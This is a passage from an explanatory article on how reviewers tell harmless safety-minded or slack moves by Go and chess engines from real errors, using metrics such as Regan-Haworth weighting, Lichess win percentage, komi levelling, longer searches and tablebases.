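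Caution may even have saved some games. Partway through its training, the second adversary began to lose more often to a very early and weak KataGo network, while it was beating the stronger ones without search. The reviewer found that the weak network made many defensive moves when far ahead, even where other moves would have gained more points. Some of these defensive moves happened to rescue the group under attack. The team's hypothesis, based on a small sample of games, is that the network had not seen the trap and simply defended a lot, as beginners do. This suggests that a safe move can protect a lead better than one that gains more points.

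With the invented figures, a defensive move that gives up three points of a ten-point lead raises the chance of losing through small misreadings by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it removes more than nine-tenths of the danger to the large group. With a lead of 40 points, the same move raises that chance by about 0.0005 percentage points, so it is worthwhile even if it removes only one two-thousandth of the danger. A slack move that protects nothing gives up as many points and leaves the group just as exposed.

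## How reviewers separate harmless moves from real errors

To tell a protective move from a pointless one, a reviewer first has to measure how much the move worsened the player's position. Chess researchers faced this problem when they began grading human players with engines, and at first they mostly left out decided positions.

### Leaving out decided positions

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty to compare fourteen world champions. For more than 37,000 positions from title matches, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of the move played from its evaluation of the best move it found. They counted a difference of more than one pawn as a blunder.

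In "Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions" (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko ignored a move if the evaluations of both that move and the engine's choice lay outside the range from −2 to +2 pawns. They argued that a player with a decisive advantage often picks a less risky move that is still good enough to win, while a player in a lost position may deliberately choose a worse move that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. Counting such moves as errors would penalise players for sensibly playing safe or gambling.

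A fixed limit can treat nearly identical moves very differently. A drop from +5 to +2.1 is ignored, but a drop to +1.9 counts as a blunder of 3.1 pawns. Read literally, the rule even ignores a move that takes a player from +3 to −3, because both values lie outside the range.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, estimated players' strength from their moves alone, using the engine Rybka 3. They skipped positions in which either side led by more than three pawns and rescaled the losses in the rest. In more than 150,000 games, the average loss per move grew steadily as the advantage increased from zero, although they had expected players to become less exact only once it passed about a pawn. Players who were behind also lost more per move than players who were ahead by the same amount.

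To correct for this, they gave each small loss a weight of 1/(1 + x), where x is the size of the advantage or disadvantage in pawns. Adding up the weights, a drop from +a to +b counts as

ln(1 + a) − ln(1 + b).

A drop from +2 to +1 then counts as 0.41 and a drop from −2 to −3 as 0.29, although each costs one pawn.

Regan and Haworth also had Rybka evaluate nearly all the legal moves, whereas Guid and Bratko had looked at two. If five moves are about equally good, a strong player should choose each of them roughly a fifth of the time, so a player who chooses one of the four that the engine didn't rank first probably hasn't made a mistake.

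Both methods suit their purpose of comparing players, but neither can show whether an engine's slack moves are harmless. A fixed limit removes those moves before anyone has checked them. The rescaling describes how people play when they are ahead or behind, and some of the losses it discounts may have been real errors.

### Pawns lost and winning chances lost

A reviewer can instead keep every position and measure the loss in winning chances. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) defines a move's *win probability loss* as the difference between a strong engine's win probability before and after the move.

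The chess site Lichess uses this measure in its game reviews. It converts a Stockfish evaluation of x pawns into a percentage with a formula that simplifies to

Win% = 100/(1 + exp(−0.368x)).

Lichess based the curve on games between players rated 2300. A level position gives 50%, so the figure works like an expected score in which a draw counts half. Falling from +9 to +6 and falling from +1 to −2 are both three-pawn drops in the engine's evaluation. The first lowers the figure from 96.5% to 90.1%, a loss of about 6 percentage points, while the second lowers it from 59.1% to 32.4%, a loss of about 27. Lichess then turns the percentage drop into an accuracy score for the move, which is 75% in the first case and 29% in the second.

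The contrast is far sharper between two engines. According to Stockfish's release notes, an evaluation of +1 has, since version 15.1, meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. An evaluation of zero means an almost certain draw. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a test page for a development version of Stockfish, includes the latest fit of this model to about two million games that Stockfish played against itself. That fit corresponds to s = 0.2 in the win and loss formulas from the contempt example, with m as the displayed evaluation.

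The next table applies three measures to the same loss of three pawns. The Regan–Haworth figures come from applying their formula beyond their three-pawn limit.

| Evaluation before and after | Regan–Haworth scaled loss | Lichess, percentage points | Stockfish against itself, percentage points of expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 → +9 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| +9 → +6 | 0.36 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| +5 → +2 | 0.69 | 18.7 | 0.3 |
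| +1 → −2 | 1.79 | 26.7 | 74.7 |
| −6 → −9 | 0.36 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

The Lichess column is unsuitable for judging games between engines. A drop from +5 to +2 counts as serious in that column because a player rated 2300 often fails to win from +2, but Stockfish almost always wins from there.

The value of a displayed pawn has also changed over time. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a 50% chance of winning corresponded to a Stockfish evaluation of 1.13 pawns in June 2020 and 1.67 pawns in July 2022. The developers then fixed +1.00 to mean a 50% chance, but they still have to adjust the conversion as the engine changes. In September 2026 they changed only the displayed numbers, so that a position previously shown as +0.78 now shows as about +1.00. If Lichess applied its formula unchanged to the new display, the drop from +9 to +6 would lower the winning chances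 by about 4 percentage points instead of 6.4, and the drop from +1 to −2 would lower them by more than 33. A reviewer who compares losses from different years therefore needs to know which version produced them.

Reviewers can't tell from a loss in pawns whether the result was ever in doubt, and they miss wasteful play in a decided game if they measure only the loss in win probability. Lichess warns that a long, lopsided endgame can raise a player's accuracy score even if the player handled it clumsily. Lc0's aimless moves with king and rook would score close to 100%.

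### Points and winning chances in Go

Go tools can display both win rate and score because KataGo estimates both. KaTrain's *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs* describes dots whose colour shows how many points a move lost. A large dot means the opponent punished the mistake, and a small dot means the mistake had little effect on the score. In the forum thread where lightvector discussed KataGo's score estimate, a participant called spook posted a chart of win rate and score through a whole game.

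Point estimates can mislead if they show the average result of self-play. Lightvector gave the example of an even game in which a player makes an endgame slip worth exactly four points. Sound play from there loses by about four, but KataGo chooses a wild move that occasionally wins and usually loses heavily, for an average loss of 20 points. Displaying that average would make the slip look like a 20-point mistake. Displaying how many points would make the game even would show it as a four-point mistake.

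The same difference appears at the start of a game. KataGo's average had valued a pass on the first move at −20 points, while its estimate of fair komi implied about −14. Lightvector attributed the other six points to risks that the network predicted the player would take much later.

His replacement did not fully solve the problem. If the search predicts that the player will give up points for a better chance of winning, the displayed lead already reflects that sacrifice. A reviewer who compares only the numbers before and after the move may then see no change in points or win probability, even though the engine has just made a safety trade.

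### Comparing the move with an alternative

It is better to compare the move played with the move that would have kept the points. The reviewer plays each move on the board and searches both resulting positions for the same length of time. These separate searches are needed because the original search may have spent only a few playouts on the alternative, so its listed value may be mostly noise. Asking the engine for several moves at once is no substitute because, according to Stockfish's user guide, this weakens the search for the best one.

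Suppose the alternative keeps four more points. If its win probability is clearly lower, the engine probably traded points for safety. If the two estimates are too close to tell apart, the choice was arbitrary. If the alternative's win probability is clearly higher, the move was an error by the engine's own estimate, and the original search was too short or too narrow to find the better move.

Repeating the original search helps reviewers confirm that a choice was arbitrary. KataGo's results vary from run to run, which is why *Analysing KataGo* averages five runs of each experiment. An engine that picks a different move each time is choosing among moves it rates as nearly equal. If it always picks the same move, the choice may still be arbitrary, because the policy network can break a tie the same way every time. A participant in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique* suggested having Lc0 choose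 at random among moves with equal winning chances. That would reveal such ties, but it wouldn't help the engine make progress.

The policy network's probabilities show how unusual a move is for that network. In *Identifying Brilliant Moves With Leela Chess Zero*, jk_182 searched for brilliant moves by selecting those to which Lc0's policy gave less than 2.5%, then using Stockfish to keep only those that were the best available. A low probability is therefore not evidence of an error. Alexei Shirov's bishop sacrifice of 1998 had a probability of 1.34%. But every move of Nigel Short's celebrated king march against Jan Timman had a probability of at least 7%, so moves that amaze people need not be unusual for the network.

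These figures help explain why the engine chose its move, but they don't show whether the choice was right. The loops led KataGo to estimate its winning chances at above 99% in positions it went on to lose. When a network misjudges a position like this, using the same network to compare two moves repeats the error.

### Levelling the game

In Go, a reviewer can change the komi until the engine rates the game as even, then see whether it still plays the same move. In the first section's example, the leader gives up four points to settle the board, but would keep them if the opponent received ten extra points.

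If the engine switches to the larger move when the komi is changed so that every point counts, it was able to find the extra points and gave them up because they hardly affected its chance of winning. If it still plays the original move, its estimate of that move's value in points is probably higher than the reviewer's, and one of the two estimates is wrong. A switch alone doesn't show whether the original move was a safety trade or an arbitrary choice, because the engine stops making both when every point counts. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to go back to the estimates with the real komi.

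Reviewers can also use levelling to measure how many points a move loses compared with an alternative. They find the komi that makes the game even after each of the two moves, then take the difference.

The test requires an engine trained with many komi values, such as KataGo. Even KataGo may change its style when the game looks close, so the two searches can differ in more than how much a point is worth.

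Chess has no komi to adjust, but a reviewer can change Lc0's objective by turning on the moves-left bonus, which favors faster wins. If Lc0 then stops shuffling its pieces, it was already able to find a way to make progress but had no reason to prefer it. If it keeps shuffling, it may be unable to find one, or its prediction of how many moves remain may be wrong.

### Searching longer

A longer search can expose an oversight if the refutation lies just beyond the reach of the original search. But the displayed depth is a poor guide to how complete a search was. According to Stockfish's user guide, the engine discards more than 90% of moves, and version 15.1 examined an average of only about 1.5 moves per position at a depth of 50 half-moves. It can therefore miss a short mate that a complete search would find at a much lower depth. Reviewers can force the engine to consider a suspicious reply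 by playing it on the board and searching from there.

Longer searches don't always give better answers. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests the engine on 22 endgame problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, using versions that have an exact solution. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point. With a strong network, KataGo's success rate first rose as the search grew, then began to fall.

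In one problem, KataGo found a winning move at about 1,600 playouts and later abandoned it for a losing one. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so they gave no sign of the mistake. In another problem, which had only one winning move, KataGo rated every move below 40%, and after 25,600 playouts it was searching almost nothing but a losing move.

If the engine switches to a different move during a long search, the position deserves closer study. But agreement between a short search and a long one is only weak evidence that the move is sound, since both use the same network.

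### Playing both moves out

The reviewer can also play a series of games from the position after each move and compare the results. The first section's safety trade raises the chance of winning from 97.7% to 99.9%, and the reviewer needs about 460 games per move to separate the two by three standard errors. Separating 99.0% from 98.9% takes about 190,000 games per move. A few hundred games are therefore enough to confirm a large safety trade, but not to show that a slack move didn't reduce the chance of winning.

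In lightvector's thread, Bantari proposed checking KataGo's point estimates by having it play a position out against itself many times. In lightvector's example, the average margin would show the same misleading 20-point loss, so counting wins and adjusting the komi is safer.

The results also depend on who plays the games. Hamade and colleagues paired strong chess engines with Maia, an engine trained to imitate weak human players, and tossed a coin before each move to decide which partner would make it. One of their engines looked two half-moves ahead and took into account that Maia might play next. Paired with Maia, it scored 66.5% against a team of Lc0 and Maia, although it scored only 14% against Lc0 when playing ordinary chess alone.

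| Average win probability loss per move | Lc0's team | The adapted engine's team |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partner | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Maia | 4.21 | 3.37 |

The adapted engine played slightly worse than Lc0 by a strong engine's estimates, but it left Maia positions in which Maia made smaller mistakes. A reviewer who looked only at the strong partners' moves would have marked some of the moves that helped the team as errors. A defender's moves in a lost position can be misjudged in the same way. Games between two copies of the engine don't show how hard the defence was for a human opponent to beat, and games against an imitation of human play are a better test.

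### Asking a second engine

A second engine helps most if it goes wrong in different positions from the first. Stockfish and Lc0 use different networks and search methods, and tests by Sadmine and colleagues suggest that their weaknesses differ too. In won positions with rook against rook, Stockfish's network chose a wrong move 1.63% of the time and Lc0's 0.23%. With queen and bishop against a pawn, the rates were 0.40% for Stockfish's network and 1.14% for Lc0's.

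Engines with similar training can share a blind spot, as KataGo, Leela Zero and the vision transformer did with loops. If all three agree on a move, that may be little more evidence than one engine's evaluation.

A second engine's agreement that a move is safe is weaker evidence if both engines share a blind spot. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the moves one engine calls safe are real errors, and that a second engine misses 10% of those errors and never objects to a harmless move. If the second engine also calls a move safe, the chance of an error falls to about 0.1%. But if half of the errors come from a shared blind spot, the second engine misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so its agreement lowers the chance of an error only to about 0.55%.

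In chess, Stockfish is a reasonable check on Lc0. Go has no equally strong engine of a very different kind, so a careful human reader can be more useful than another network. For example, fairly weak players could see the danger in KataGo's loops.

### Exact answers

A tablebase avoids these problems in the positions it covers. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced that Lichess offers a free one, completed by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man, for positions with up to seven pieces. In these positions it shows errors that change the result, but not moves that only make the win harder or the defence easier to break.

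Stockfish's displayed evaluation can mislead reviewers. Since version 16, Stockfish has shown a winning tablebase position as +200, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each half-move needed to reach it. If the evaluation falls from +199.5 to +8 after a move, the position may still be won, and the drop may only mean that the search no longer reaches the tablebase position.

Exact solvers for Go work only on endgames in which safe stones divide the board into small separate areas, but they provide one of the few direct measurements of moves that look too small. *Analysing KataGo* includes 125 positions in which one move gained more locally than any other. With the strong network and 100 playouts, KataGo chose a move that kept the best result in 97.6% of them, but it chose the locally largest move in only 85.0%. In about one position in eight, then, it chose a smaller move without worsening the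 result, and a reviewer who judged by local size would have marked that move as a mistake.

### What one move can reveal

Almost any legal move is the best choice for some objective. If an engine gives away two points in a won game, that move is consistent with maximising its chance of winning, with aiming to win by exactly half a point, and with trying to win by as much as possible and failing.

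If the engine's estimates are available, each choice limits what exchange rate it could be using between points and win probability. Suppose an engine gives up four points for an extra 2.1 percentage points of win probability. If its exchange rate is fixed, a point is worth no more to it than about half a percentage point. In another position it refuses to give up one point for 0.3 percentage points, so a point must be worth at least 0.3. If it later gives up three points for 0.2, a point would have to be worth less than 0.07, so no fixed rate can explain all three choices. Perhaps the last one was arbitrary, or the exchange rate depends on the score, as it does in KataGo.

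A record of games also helps when there are no estimates. An engine whose only objective is winning should lose many points when it is far ahead and few when the game is close, while one with poor endgame technique should lose points in both situations. Cerioli and colleagues found that their engines erred far less often before the win probability first passed 90%, which fits the first pattern. Changing an engine's objective while keeping the opponents the same gives stronger evidence, such as the larger margins of the SAI networks with bonus points.

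A record can also limit how often an engine loses from positions it considers won. Suppose that it plays n independent games from such positions and loses none. If its true loss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. After 200 games without a loss, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below about 1.5%. One loss in 200 games would raise the limit to about 2.4%, and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 games without a loss.

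In the SAI experiment, Leela Zero won 200 straight games against a weak network on a 9×9 board, which shows that it rarely lost to that network even when it played slack moves. The slack moves may still have raised its loss rate, for example from 0.1% to 1%, because 200 games are too few to detect that difference. A low loss rate against one opponent also doesn't guarantee a low rate against others. KataGo could have won 200 games in a row against ordinary players and still lost nearly all of the next 200 to an adversary trained to build loops.

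### Four moves under test

AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it played move 79 against Lee Sedol, so it was not choosing among equally winning moves. The estimate stayed high for several moves afterwards, so a reviewer relying only on AlphaGo's figures would not have flagged the move. But AI Sensei found that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after Lee's wedge, and human commentators had already found a better reply. The human analysis matters because KataGo's design is close to AlphaGo's, which makes KataGo a less independent check. Together, the two analyses make a real error very likely, though nobody has proved the result with perfect play.

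AlphaGo's move 87 was an easily answered threat. To test whether it reduced Black's remaining chances, a reviewer could have KataGo play the game out many times after the threat and after a quiet alternative. But to learn why AlphaGo played the move, the reviewer would need AlphaGo's estimates for the alternatives and for each of Lee's replies, which the published accounts don't give.

White played move 126 in the AlphaGo self-play game while the game was still close, so comparing it with the larger move in KataGo would probably settle whether it was an error. If White had had a 99% chance of winning, the same comparison might have found no measurable difference, and changing the komi to make the game even would have been the better test.

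Lc0's shuffle with king and rook is the easiest case to judge because a tablebase covers every position. After each waiting move, the reviewer checks whether White can still force mate within the fifty-move limit. A move that makes this impossible is a real error. Lc0 still delivered mate in time, but Stockfish may have defended badly after such a move.

### Without the estimates or a stronger judge

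The engine's estimates can show reviewers why it chose a move, including whether it intended a safety trade, but they can't confirm that the danger was real or that the engine hadn't missed another one. Reviewers can find the errors with a stronger judge, but its assessment alone won't always show whether a harmless move was a deliberate trade or an arbitrary choice.

A reviewer can count points, replay old games and record how often the engine wins. This may show that the engine's slack moves become rarer in close games, or that it seldom loses to a certain kind of opponent, but it can't show whether a particular slack move in a complicated position was necessary, or even safe. Even if the engine won that game, the move may have been unsafe, because the opponent may have missed the danger too.
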